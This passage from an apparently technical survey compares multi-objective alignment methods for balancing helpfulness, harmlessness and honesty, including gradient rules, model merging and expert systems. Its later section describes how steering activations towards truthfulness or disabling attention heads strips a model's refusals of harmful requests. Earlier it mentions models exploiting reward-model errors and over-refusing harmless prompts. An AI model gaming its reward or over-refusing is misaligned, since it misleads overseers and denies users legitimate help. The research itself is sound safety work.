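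For two objectives, earlier methods already use these directions. At p = 1, both rescaled gradients have length 1, so the point nearest the origin on the segment between them is always the midpoint. Both coefficients are therefore ½, and the step has the same direction as Nash-MTL's. At p = 2, if the gradients conflict, the step has the same direction as PCGrad's. A formula in the paper's appendix applies the coefficients to the ordinary losses instead of the rescaled gradients. Taken literally, it would turn GAPO with p = 1 into an equally weighted sum of the losses. The formula may be shorthand, and a comparison with the equally weighted sum could settle this, but the main results do not include one.

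Li and colleagues compute gradients for the last layer only, so the guarantee that both objectives improve applies to that layer and not to the whole model. Suppose that over the whole model the two gradients are equally long and have a cosine of −0.6, but in the last layer the harmlessness gradient is three times as long as the helpfulness gradient. GAPO with p = 1, using the last layer to set the loss weights, would give harmlessness a third of the weight of helpfulness. Harmlessness would then get worse, because its change over the whole model is proportional to ⅓ − 0.6.

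The table below gives the full results. PPO-H was trained only on helpfulness and PPO-S only on harmlessness. Fast RL starts with equal reward weights and adjusts them during training. MGDA is the version without rescaling. "Safe" is the percentage of harmless answers, and "Mean" is the average of the two scores. The PKU columns use test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the HH columns use test prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that was not used in this training.

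| Model | Helpful, PKU | Helpful, HH | Harmless, PKU | Harmless, HH | Safe, PKU | Safe, HH | Mean, PKU | Mean, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 5.75 | 1.78 | 5.25 | 69.24 | 75.17 | 2.06 | 5.50 |
| PPO-H | 9.52 | 9.44 | −11.77 | −5.02 | 38.88 | 51.25 | −1.12 | 2.21 |
| PPO-S | −7.21 | −2.53 | 13.05 | 13.07 | 99.48 | 99.83 | 2.92 | 5.27 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 7.62 | 1.83 | 5.70 | 68.35 | 75.82 | 3.42 | 6.66 |
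| Fast RL | 6.93 | 12.37 | 6.08 | 8.54 | 79.79 | 86.82 | 6.50 | 10.45 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 10.90 | 5.94 | 8.22 | 79.64 | 84.00 | 6.64 | 9.56 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 12.56 | 7.92 | 9.82 | 83.82 | 89.49 | 7.70 | 11.19 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 12.87 | 6.81 | 9.58 | 82.19 | 88.88 | 7.24 | 11.23 |

On the PKU prompts, GAPO with p = 1 scored 2 points higher than MGDA on harmlessness and about the same on helpfulness. On the HH prompts, it was more helpful than PPO-H, the model trained for helpfulness alone. PPO-H may have learned behaviors that the reward model scored highly on its training prompts but that did not carry over to the HH prompts.

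These scores come from the same reward and cost models that guided training, so a model can raise them by exploiting those models' errors. Li and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge answers to 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 provocative ones for harmlessness. GAPO with p = 1 again did better than Safe RLHF. It also did much better than GAPO with p = 2, although their scores in the table are close. So the choice of judge can affect the results as much as the choice between similar methods.

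A weighted sum of the rewards is compared only with P-GAPO, a variant of GAPO that multiplies the unit-length gradients by the user's preferred weights. P-GAPO did better in most cases at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Four weightings of one model are too few to conclude that GAPO beats a tuned weighted sum.

### RACO

RACO (Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies CAGrad to DPO losses. The user sets the weights w₁ and w₂, and RACO starts from the weighted gradient g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ instead of the plain average. It then adds CAGrad's correction, a mixture of g₁ and g₂ with its own coefficients. Chen and colleagues found that these coefficients often favoured the objective the user cared less about, so RACO caps each one at the user's weight.

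Take the unit-length gradients (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) and user weights of (0.8, 0.2). The weighted gradient is (0.68, 0.16), with gains of 0.68 for objective 1 and −0.28 for objective 2. With a radius of about 0.91, CAGrad chooses the coefficients (0.1, 0.9) and steps along (0.35, 0.70). Both objectives then gain 0.35, and the user's four-to-one preference has disappeared. RACO clips the coefficients to

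(min(0.1, 0.8), min(0.9, 0.2)) = (0.1, 0.2).

The correction now mixes the gradients in a ratio of 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 9. RACO rescales the correction to its former length, which makes the step (0.60, 0.79), with gains of 0.60 and 0.27. Both objectives still improve, but the preferred one improves more.

Rescaling can undo this protection. If the radius is too small to equalise the gains, CAGrad puts all the weight on the lagging objective. Clipping then reduces the weights from (0, 1) to (0, 0.2), but rescaling restores the original correction, so the step does not change. In the example, this happens at a radius of 0.4, the value Chen and colleagues used for their Qwen and Llama instruction models.

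Their convergence theorem covers any radius ρ below 1 and any fixed step size η up to 1/L, where L bounds the curvature of the weighted loss. Any point at which training settles is then stationary for the weighted loss, and therefore Pareto-stationary. Within the first T steps, the smallest squared length of the weighted gradient is at most

2ℒ(θ₀) / (η(1 − ρ²)T),

where ℒ(θ₀) is the weighted loss at the start. Like CAGrad, RACO can therefore differ from a plain weighted sum only in the path it takes and in which of the same stopping points it reaches. The proof assumes exact gradients, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover minibatch training.

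For two objectives, they also proved that clipping never weakens CAGrad's guaranteed one-step reduction of the weighted loss and usually strengthens it. The proof does not compare RACO with a plain weighted sum. In a toy problem with weights of 0.05 and 0.95, the weighted loss after 100 steps was 0.20 for the plain sum, 0.22 for RACO and 0.27 for CAGrad. The loss of the low-weight objective rose from 1.41 to 2.87 for the plain sum, 2.19 for RACO and 1.77 for CAGrad.

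Chen and colleagues trained four four-billion-parameter models on BeaverTails: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, putting harmlessness first. The only two baselines were AMoPO, which adapts the weights of its preference losses during training, and a weighted sum of DPO losses.

At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates from 53% to 77%. At equal weights, it won five of the eight, and its win rates ranged from 47% to 71%. At a helpfulness weight of 0.2, it beat both baselines on the instruction-tuned Qwen model, with win rates of 64% and 79%, but lost to one baseline on the base Qwen model (43%) and to both on the instruction-tuned Gemma model (48% and 46%).

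The published percentages are all consistent with a test of 83 prompts in which ties counted as half a win. With so few prompts, two equally good methods could produce a win rate anywhere from 39% to 61%. RACO's larger wins fall outside this range, but its smaller wins and all its losses fall within it. Its advantage was most consistent when the user gave harmlessness little weight, which is where a correction that protects the neglected objective helps most, particularly if the judge puts harmlessness first.

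A weighted sum with a less extreme weight might have achieved the same result. Chen and colleagues partly address this by plotting both methods at five weights, and RACO had the better overall trade-off on all four models. However, they chose RACO's radius separately for different models. They left out methods that generate answers during training, including Safe RLHF and GAPO, and did not test PCGrad or MGDA. The results are encouraging for RACO against a simple weighted sum of DPO losses, but they give little evidence of how it ranks among the other rules.

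### Pareto-Lenient Consensus

In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that methods of this kind are too restrictive. A method that must improve every objective at each step has to stop at a Pareto-stationary point, even if a much better model lies beyond a region where one objective temporarily gets worse. A weighted sum can also stall when its terms cancel. Their alternative, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), allows a loss on one objective when the others gain enough.

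PLC works on advantages instead of gradients. The advantage of a token (a word or part of a word) is how much better than expected it turned out for a given objective. For a single token, each objective's gradient is its advantage times the same vector, so advantages with opposite signs mean exactly opposed gradients. If an objective has a negative advantage while the weighted total S of the others' advantages is positive, PLC multiplies the negative one by

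2σ(−S/τ),

which lies between 0 and 1. With two objectives, S is simply the other objective's advantage. The temperature τ controls how sharply the penalty shrinks.

Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, with equal weights and τ = 0.5. A weighted sum gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so training makes the token less likely. PLC multiplies the harmlessness term by 0.24 and gets 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26, so training makes the token more likely. The discount depends on the size of the helpfulness advantage, not on the severity of the harm. This is worrying in a safety method, and nearly the reverse of Safe RLHF, which increases the penalty on harm when there is too much of it.

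The theory does not show that the stalls are real traps. Tan and colleagues identify a trap by checking whether the other objectives could still improve if one were allowed to get worse. When two gradients are exactly opposed, this check always finds a trap, even at a genuine trade-off with no better solution beyond it. Their proof that PLC improves the weighted total after leaving a stall assumes that the total curves upward in the direction of the step, which amounts to assuming that there is something to gain. The convergence proof also assumes that the advantages shrink to zero near the optimum.

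The experimental evidence is stronger, but it also has problems. Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on HH-RLHF, weighting the objectives equally. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 rated answers to 500 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. Rewarded soups merges the weights of models trained on single objectives, and RiC writes the desired rewards into the prompt.

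| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
| RiC | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 |
| Rewarded soups | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 |

PLC also had the best mean score with a one-billion-parameter model, and the best Pareto fronts on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. But the GAPO baseline was probably weaker than it could have been, since it ran at a quarter of PLC's learning rate and one of the two single-objective models averaged 7.13, slightly above GAPO.

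The fairest comparison removed only the leniency from PLC, which turns the method into a weighted sum. The reward then levelled off well below that of full PLC. Tan and colleagues attribute this to premature convergence, but they do not report the length of the gradient at the plateau, which would show whether training had reached a stationary point.

Their test of different temperatures, on humour and helpfulness, also suggests that the benefit is fragile. The two rewards added up to 2.68 at τ = 0.01, 1.66 at τ = 0.5, 2.38 at τ = 1 and 1.77 at τ = 5. The rule is close to a weighted sum at τ = 5, yet it did slightly better there than at τ = 0.5, the value listed for the main experiments. This irregular pattern may simply reflect differences between runs.

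### Changing the answers or the prompts

None of these methods can remove a conflict between the labels themselves. Developers can discard the opposed pairs instead, but in Moxin Li and colleagues' experiment, models trained on fewer of them covered a narrower range of trade-offs, although they scored higher. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise shows, in a small example, that training only on pairs without conflict misses large parts of the Pareto front. Pairs on which both labels agree teach a model to prefer answers that are better in every respect, but they don't show how much helpfulness to give up for a safer answer.

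*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) tests the same remedy in a system that chooses which pairs to have labelled. One version excluded conflicting pairs and spent the same labelling budget on other pairs. The paper concludes that well-chosen conflicting pairs can be useful training data.

Moxin Li and colleagues' solution, SIPO, adds a third answer that is better than both originals on both goals. For a dangerous request, this might be a refusal that also helps with a legitimate need behind the question. The model drafts answers under several weightings of the two goals, then criticises and revises them. SIPO keeps a draft only if models trained on the individual objectives, and mixtures of those models, all score it above both originals. Further DPO training teaches the model to prefer the new answer to each of the old ones, so the helpfulness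 and harmlessness labels no longer conflict. On BeaverTails, this raised the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards by an average of 2.1 and 3.0 points over the baselines. The filter depends on how accurate the scoring models are, and for some requests there may be no answer that improves on both originals in both respects.

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) sampled many answers per prompt and concludes that the limit comes from the prompt, which restricts the combinations of rewards any answer can achieve. Its method, MORA, finds prompts that bring out only one kind of reward and rewrites them so that a good answer has to serve several goals. With MORA, training for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together raised the overall reward by an average of 4.6%. The rewriting improves the training data, but users will still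 send prompts of the original kind.

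## Honesty trained together with other goals

A model is honest if its statements match what it holds to be true, and truthful if they match the facts. A model that has learned a misconception from its training data and repeats it is honest but not truthful. Annotators can check an answer against the facts but cannot look up what the model holds to be true, so datasets need a substitute for honesty.

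Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. The truthfulness score covers whether the answer is consistent with the prompt, real-world knowledge and itself. The honesty score covers how well the uncertainty expressed in the answer matches the limits of the model's knowledge. The honesty prompt in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) explicitly has the judge compare the answer's confidence with its correctness. Phrases such as "I guess" and refusals to answer count as uncertainty, and an answer without any such sign counts as confident.

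Honesty in this sense means calibration. Confident answers score well on both labels if correct and badly on both if wrong, so the labels differ mainly when the model hedges. A misconception that the model states confidently counts as dishonest, even if the model is sincere.

### MGDA-Decoupled

Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained models on all four UltraFeedback labels at once. Their method, MGDA-Decoupled, is another attempt to correct MGDA's bias towards short gradients. GAPO rescales each gradient by its length, whereas MGDA-Decoupled divides each gradient by its loss. It finds coefficients c₁, …, c_K, none negative and adding up to one, that minimise

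|c₁g₁/ℓ₁ + … + c_K g_K/ℓ_K|²,

and then steps along

d = c₁g₁ + … + c_K g_K.

The first line applies MGDA to the logarithms of the losses, a method that FAMO approximates. But the second line applies the resulting coefficients to the original gradients, not the scaled ones. An objective gets a large coefficient if its gradient is small relative to its remaining loss, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues treat as a sign that the objective is still far from its optimum.

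Because the two lines use different gradients, the method loses MGDA's guarantee of improving every objective. In the running example, with g₁ = (1, 0), g₂ = (−1.8, 2.4) and losses of 1 and 3, both coefficients are ½. The step is (−0.4, 1.2), half the plain sum, which makes objective 1 worse, whereas FAMO's ideal step improves both objectives. The guarantee holds only when the losses are equal, because the method then reduces to plain MGDA.

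Its advantage shows on the toy problem mentioned earlier, where plain MGDA stalls on a circle. The problem has two weights, a and b, and the losses

ℓ₁ = a² + (b − 1)²

ℓ₂ = 20 [exp((a² + b² − 1)²) − 1].

The first loss is zero only at (0, 1). The second is zero everywhere on the circle of radius 1 around the origin, which includes that point, so the two objectives are fully compatible. Training starts at (0.8, −0.2), where both losses are a little over 2. The gradients still conflict strongly there, with a cosine of −0.74, and the second is eight times as long as the first.

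Plain MGDA stalls because the gradient of ℓ₂ shrinks to zero on the circle, so ℓ₂ gets nearly all the weight. Dividing the gradient by the loss reverses this. When u = a² + b² − 1 is small, ℓ₂ is about 20u² and its gradient has length about 80|u|, so the scaled gradient has length about 4/|u|. This length grows without limit near the circle, which shifts the weight to ℓ₁.

MGDA-Decoupled came within 0.01 of the shared optimum in 265 steps. MGDA-Normalised, which uses GAPO's unit-length gradients, took 319 steps. GroupDRO, which raises the weights of objectives with high losses and ignores the angles between gradients, took 823. The equally weighted sum also got that close, but took 1,201 steps.

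MGDA-Decoupled's improvement over plain MGDA depends on ℓ₂ reaching zero. Adding 0.5 to ℓ₂ would leave both original gradients unchanged, but the scaled gradient would vanish on the circle, so the method should stall there too. A DPO loss on noisy or contradictory labels cannot reach zero either. MGDA-Decoupled could therefore give most of the weight to an objective on which the model has already learned all it can from the labels.

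### Four objectives from one dataset

For the language-model experiments, Vári-Kakas and colleagues formed all six pairs of the four answers to each prompt. They added a pair to an objective's dataset if its two answers had different scores on that objective. They trained Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-0.5B, two small instruction-tuned models, for one epoch with DPO. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with the highest-rated answers in the dataset.

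The judge's definitions did not match the training labels, so the experiment trained calibration but tested for deception. Under the judge's definitions, an honest answer should not lie or deceive, and a truthful answer should "actively reveal the full truth of a matter".

The table shows Gemma's net win rates, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. "Summed scores" means adding the four ratings and running ordinary DPO on the total.

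| Training | Instructions | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| MGDA-Normalised | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.9 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| GroupDRO | 5.3 | 6.3 | 18.9 | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| Equal weights | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 14.8 |
| Summed scores | 4.7 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 11.1 | 14.6 |
| None (starting model) | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 | 13.8 |

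MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights by 0.3 to 0.7 points on each objective and by 1.2 points overall. It was the only method with a significant overall gain over the starting model (2.3 points before rounding). Its gains on instruction following and helpfulness were also significant, as was GroupDRO's gain on honesty. However, about one of the 20 tests would come out significant by chance even if training had changed nothing.

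None of these tests compared a method against equal weights. GroupDRO's overall gain of 1.5 points over the starting model was not significant, so the 1.2-point difference between MGDA-Decoupled and equal weights probably isn't either. The judge also rated nearly half the Gemma answers as ties on honesty, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues attribute partly to creative prompts that involve no factual claims.

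On Qwen, every method improved significantly on the starting model. MGDA-Decoupled gained 4.7 points overall and equal weights gained about 4. MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights on all four objectives with both models, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues take as a sign that it gets closer to the Pareto front. This consistency is mildly encouraging, but each model's four scores come from the same answers, so they are not independent evidence.

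The comparison also leaves out plain MGDA. Every DPO loss starts at log 2, so MGDA-Decoupled takes the same first step as plain MGDA, and the two methods stay close as long as the four losses fall at similar rates. It is therefore unclear whether dividing by the loss made any difference here.

### Whether honesty conflicts with the other goals

Equal weights improved all four scores on both models, by 0.1 to 1.4 points on Gemma and 0.7 to 4.0 points on Qwen. This suggests that the objectives mostly agree, so a rule for resolving conflict can add little. Vári-Kakas and colleagues offer several reasons for this. Honesty and truthfulness may be correlated on some prompts, the four datasets share most of their answers, and DPO's pull towards the reference model can make gradients look more aligned than the labels are. They expect such a rule to help more where goals are more opposed, as with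 helpfulness and harmlessness.

*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) also found that honesty training barely reduced helpfulness. After a model was trained to abstain from questions it could not answer, its helpfulness on other requests, as rated by GPT-4, fell from 8.62 to 8.61 out of 10.

Honesty and harmlessness may be less compatible. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, trained separate copies of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with DPO and concluded that training for honesty and training for harmlessness weaken each other. Their honesty score measures truthfulness, as the percentage of answers to 500 questions that contain no hallucinations. Their harmlessness score averages the percentage of dangerous prompts that the model answers safely and the percentage of harmless but dangerous-looking prompts that it answers.

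Honesty training raised the share of safe answers from 91.2% to 92.2% on Llama-3 and from 78.1% to 84.0% on Mistral. It also lowered the share of harmless prompts that the models answered, from 27.0% to 22.0% on Llama-3 and from 74.7% to 60.8% on Mistral. The models probably became more cautious in general, which reduces helpfulness but not safety. Harmlessness training lowered the honesty score by 0.2 points on Llama-3 and 3.2 points on Mistral, or about one and 16 of the 500 answers.

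### Merging separately trained models

Developers can avoid gradient conflict by training one model per goal and combining the weights afterwards. If all the models start from the same weights θ₀ and model i ends at θᵢ, its weight change, or task vector, is Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. The simplest merge is

θ₀ + w₁Δ₁ + … + w_KΔ_K.

For two goals, the merged weights can be written as (1 − λ)θ_helpful + λθ_harmless. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a developer can then choose the balance after training by changing λ.

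When models trained separately on each objective are merged, their weight changes can still conflict. If honesty training raised a weight by 0.1 and harmlessness training lowered it by 0.3, an equal average lowers it by 0.1. TIES, a common merging method, first discards small changes. For each weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total size and averages only the changes with that sign, which here lowers the weight by 0.3. DARE randomly drops some of the weight changes before merging. In *Mitigating Model Merging Conflicts via Knowledge-Aware Task Vector Purification*, An, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute conflicts to parts of the weight changes that are irrelevant to the task, and use sample training data to find and prune them.

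TIES resolves conflicting weight changes by their size, without measuring any loss, which can hide interference. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) showed this for two safety goals in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade medical prompts on four levels of harm and another to refuse disguised harmful requests. The grader was 77.0% accurate, and the other model refused 88.0% of attacks. An equal average of the two still refused 81.1% of attacks, but its grading accuracy was only 12.7%. The TIES merge refused 82.2% of attacks and graded 0.6% of prompts correctly. Guessing among four grades would score 25%, so the merged models probably often gave no grade.

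The two weight changes were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.011, but the refusal change had four to five times the norm of the other in every layer. Where their signs conflicted, TIES kept the sign of the refusal change 73.5% of the time.

A simplified calculation shows why the lengths of the weight changes matter even when their directions aren't opposed. Suppose each model sits at the minimum of its own loss, both losses curve upward equally in every direction, and the weight changes are at right angles with lengths 1 and 4. The average of the two models is 2.06 from each minimum, while the starting model was 1 from the first and 4 from the second. Excess loss grows with the square of the distance, so the merged model is worse than the starting model on objective 1, with 4.25 times the excess loss, and better on objective 2, with 0.27 times.

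The difference in length between the two weight changes does not fully explain the low grading accuracy. The refusal model had trained on about 29 times as much data as the grading model, so Choudhary and colleagues retrained it on a matched amount, which made its weight changes smaller. Grading accuracy still stayed at or below 10.5% for three of the four merging methods. The fourth method, which combines DARE and TIES, produced a model that reached 20.0% accuracy but refused only 29.2% of attacks. The researchers did not try unequal merging weights or rescale the two changes to the same length, which would be a more direct test.

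### Merging compared with joint training

Merging specialised models tends to lose more performance as the number of tasks grows. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites figures from the 2023 paper that introduced adding task vectors. Merged pairs kept 98.9% of the specialised models' performance, but a merge of all eight tasks kept 91.2%. A single model trained jointly on the eight tasks reached 99.4%.

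Yang and colleagues compared 13 methods for merging models with three ways of mixing training data, aiming for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They merged five models, three trained for one goal each and two for a pair of goals each. The best data mixture used Hummer, which limits conflict between the preference datasets.

Their own merging method, RESM, extends an earlier one called TSVM. For each layer, TSVM splits every model's weight change into components, keeps the largest, and makes the components from different models orthogonal before adding them. RESM also varies how many components each layer keeps and weights each model by its share of unusually large changes. This formula gives models with large changes more weight, although the paper's appendix describes it as a way to hold them back. Choudhary and colleagues' results suggest that the extra weight could let one goal dominate.

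The scores in the table are percentages, except for helpfulness, which is an average of eight tests, one of them on a ten-point scale. "Harmless prompts" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answers. The combined gain averages the relative gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Model and method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe answers | Harmless prompts | Combined gain |
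|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, starting model | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 | – |
| Llama-3, best mixture | 60.35 | 55.60 | 92.10 | 50.11 | 10.16% |
| Llama-3, plain average | 59.63 | 57.78 | 91.72 | 41.48 | 7.39% |
| Llama-3, TIES | 58.78 | 54.33 | 89.13 | 29.07 | 0.49% |
| Llama-3, TSVM | 59.30 | 56.20 | 89.43 | 67.76 | 13.00% |
| Llama-3, RESM | 59.62 | 58.20 | 89.92 | 69.27 | 14.97% |
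| Mistral, starting model | 41.70 | 62.17 | 78.07 | 74.68 | – |
| Mistral, best mixture | 42.50 | 62.05 | 81.85 | 75.28 | 1.53% |
| Mistral, plain average | 42.35 | 60.60 | 81.51 | 72.90 | 0.04% |
| Mistral, TIES | 42.37 | 58.73 | 82.15 | 81.13 | 0.99% |
| Mistral, TSVM | 43.02 | 61.10 | 83.25 | 78.51 | 2.45% |
| Mistral, RESM | 43.15 | 61.50 | 84.25 | 80.25 | 3.36% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is a good alternative to mixing data. But on each model only four of the 13 merging methods beat the best mixture, and only TSVM and RESM did so on both models. The comparison also favours merging because it takes the best of 13 merges but the best of only three mixtures.

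The combined gain is a poor measure of safety. On Llama-3, more than three quarters of RESM's gain comes from the harmlessness score, which rose only because the model answered more harmless prompts, while its share of safe answers fell slightly. The best mixture was safer and more helpful than RESM, but RESM was more truthful and refused less often.

On Mistral, the model trained only for honesty scored 65.2% on honesty, while all 13 merged models scored below the starting model's 62.2%. But on Llama-3, most merged models scored higher than the honesty-only model. The test had only 500 questions, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

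### Separate experts

A mixture of experts keeps the goals in separate parts of the finished model. It contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each contributes to an answer. If one expert is trained only for honesty and another only for harmlessness, each objective has zero gradient in the other's expert, so their gradients cannot conflict in those weights. The trade-off remains when an accurate answer would be dangerous, because the experts' outputs differ and the router's weights determine the compromise, much as loss weights do in joint training.

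Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, propose a system of this kind called AlignX. They use the term "axis collapse" for when training for one goal makes the model forget another and the router also sends requests to the wrong expert. They illustrate this with a plot in which the activations for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty overlap. The plot is evidence about representations, and they did not measure gradients.

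AlignX first fine-tunes a copy of the base model for each goal. It compresses each copy's weight change and average activations into a list of 256 numbers, which helps calibrate the experts. Each expert's calibration score combines a "fractal dimension" with a measure of how tightly its activations cluster. The system then blends the experts' outputs according to these scores. The fractal dimension is log N / log(1/ε), where N is the number of clusters. Since ε is fixed at 0.05, this is proportional to log N.

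The system cannot be running the published compression formula. The formula multiplies the weight change by a matrix with 256 entries for every weight, or about 1.7 trillion entries for LLaMA-2-7B, but the reported memory use is 1.7 gigabytes.

The headline results are a 171.5% higher win rate for helpfulness, a 110.1% higher honesty score and 4.3% fewer unsafe answers (a drop from 42.0% to 40.2%). All three are relative to an early-stage version of H³Fusion, an older expert system, which won only 13.8% of its comparisons. The next table compares the complete systems, all built on LLaMA-2-7B. TrinityX is an earlier system by the same three researchers. The honesty score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so it too measures truthfulness.

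| System | Win rate | Unsafe answers | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H³Fusion | 80.00% | 28.80% | 41.73% |
| TrinityX | 96.75% | 30.03% | 98.66% |
| AlignX | 91.15% | 29.35% | 91.10% |

AlignX did not lead on any of the three measures. In a separate experiment, adding the experts without the calibration reduced unsafe answers from 30.7% to 23.6% and raised the honesty score from 58.4% to 74.3%, which is some evidence that the experts help. But the full system gave 22.7% unsafe answers and had an honesty score of 78.7% in that experiment, compared with 29.4% and 91.1% in the main results, so it is hard to know how much to trust either set of figures.

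## Truthfulness and the refusal of harmful requests

Some accurate information is dangerous, so a model can't both report everything it knows and refuse every dangerous request. It can still be truthful when it refuses, because it can decline to answer without stating anything false. The forum post *A tension between two prosaic alignment subgoals* raises a further problem. Researchers want techniques that make a model report what it holds to be true, partly to detect deception, but the same techniques might extract dangerous knowledge from a model that never volunteers it.

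In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) looked for a conflict inside the network. They define a truthful model as one that answers correctly from what it knows and withholds as little harmless information as possible. Under this definition, refusing a dangerous request does not make a model less truthful, and one model could in principle do well on both goals.

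ITI and TruthX are methods that shift a model's activations towards factual answers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both improved scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but they also made the model comply with more of the harmful requests in the AdvBench and StrongReject benchmarks.

### Steering along one direction

Mahmoud and colleagues then tried to reduce hallucination to a single direction. They paired TruthfulQA questions with wrong answers and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. They kept the layer's original weights W fixed and trained only a rank-one addition, the product of two vectors b and a:

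W + α b aᵀ.

For an input h, this shifts the layer's output by α(a · h)b. The size of the shift depends on the input, but it always lies along b. A positive α pushes the model towards wrong answers, α = 0 restores the original model, and a negative α reverses what the training did. The table shows accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions and the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

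| α | TruthfulQA | AdvBench | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| −3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| −4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| −5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

Larger gains in truthfulness come with disproportionately larger losses in safety. At α = −2, TruthfulQA is up by 1.2 points and AdvBench compliance by 1.4. Between −2 and −4, TruthfulQA rises by another 7.4 points and AdvBench compliance by 66.5. A small improvement in truthfulness might therefore reduce safety only slightly, while a large one along this direction removes most of the model's refusals.

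The small improvements are doubtful, though. At α = −1, accuracy is below the original model's, and the gain at −2 is roughly ten of about 800 questions, which could easily be chance. The damage at −2 is better established. Compliance rose from about 4 to 11 of 500 AdvBench requests and from 1 to about 9 of 300 StrongReject requests. A compliance rate can also stay low while the model's preference for refusing weakens, because it counts only unsafe answers.

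At α = −5, the change is five times as large as the one the model learned, and in the opposite direction. Several of the sample answers in the paper begin with malformed words, so the steering probably damaged more than refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test a random rank-one change of the same size, which would have shown how much of the damage was specific to truthfulness.

### Attention heads that affect both behaviours

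To explain the trade-off, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 of them. They switched off one head at a time and measured how far the log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer dropped. A head's score is

(drop for the incorrect answer) − (drop for the correct answer).

If switching off a head lowers the incorrect answer's log-probability by 0.5 and the correct answer's by 0.1, the head scores 0.4 and counts as a hallucination head. The researchers found refusal heads the same way, using 157 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The two sets of heads overlapped noticeably, and steering towards truthfulness weakened both. When the researchers disabled the 20 highest-ranked heads in the overlap, compliance with harmful requests rose sharply on both benchmarks.

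This is good evidence that those heads matter for refusal, but weaker evidence that they link refusal to hallucination. The paper does not give the size of the overlap, and some overlap is expected, since two random sets of 100 heads would share about ten. Both tests used questions with the options A and B, so a head that only helps the model pick a letter could score highly in both. The set of 157 included only requests where the truthfulness steering had already broken the model's refusal, which favours finding a connection. The experiment that disabled the 20 heads measured only refusal, so it is unclear whether the model also became more truthful.

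### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that the same overlap explains why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. Their remedy first uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Ideally each feature has one meaning, even where a single head mixes several. They identify the features that most influence refusals on about 200 harmful prompts, do the same for wrong answers to 500 commonsense questions, and discard any that appear in both lists. The remaining refusal features span a subspace S. At every fine-tuning step, the gradient g becomes

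g − Π_S(g),

where Π_S(g) is the part of g that lies in S.

If a weight matrix's outputs lie in the same space as the features, such an update cannot change the layer's output along any refusal feature, whatever the input. Unlike PCGrad, this method needs no second gradient and always removes the part of the gradient in S, even when that part would have strengthened refusal. The protection is only approximate in practice because the researchers train with a version of Adam, whose rescaling can put part of the update back in S.

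Llama-3-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned twice on commonsense questions, once with only harmless data and once with harmful examples mixed in, equal to 10% of the harmless data. The remedy also uses LoRA, a common method that trains small low-rank additions to the weights. Accuracy is the average over seven tests, and the other columns give the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

| Training | Data | Accuracy | AdvBench | StrongReject |
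|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.15 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | harmless | 68.73 | 9.23 | 9.90 |
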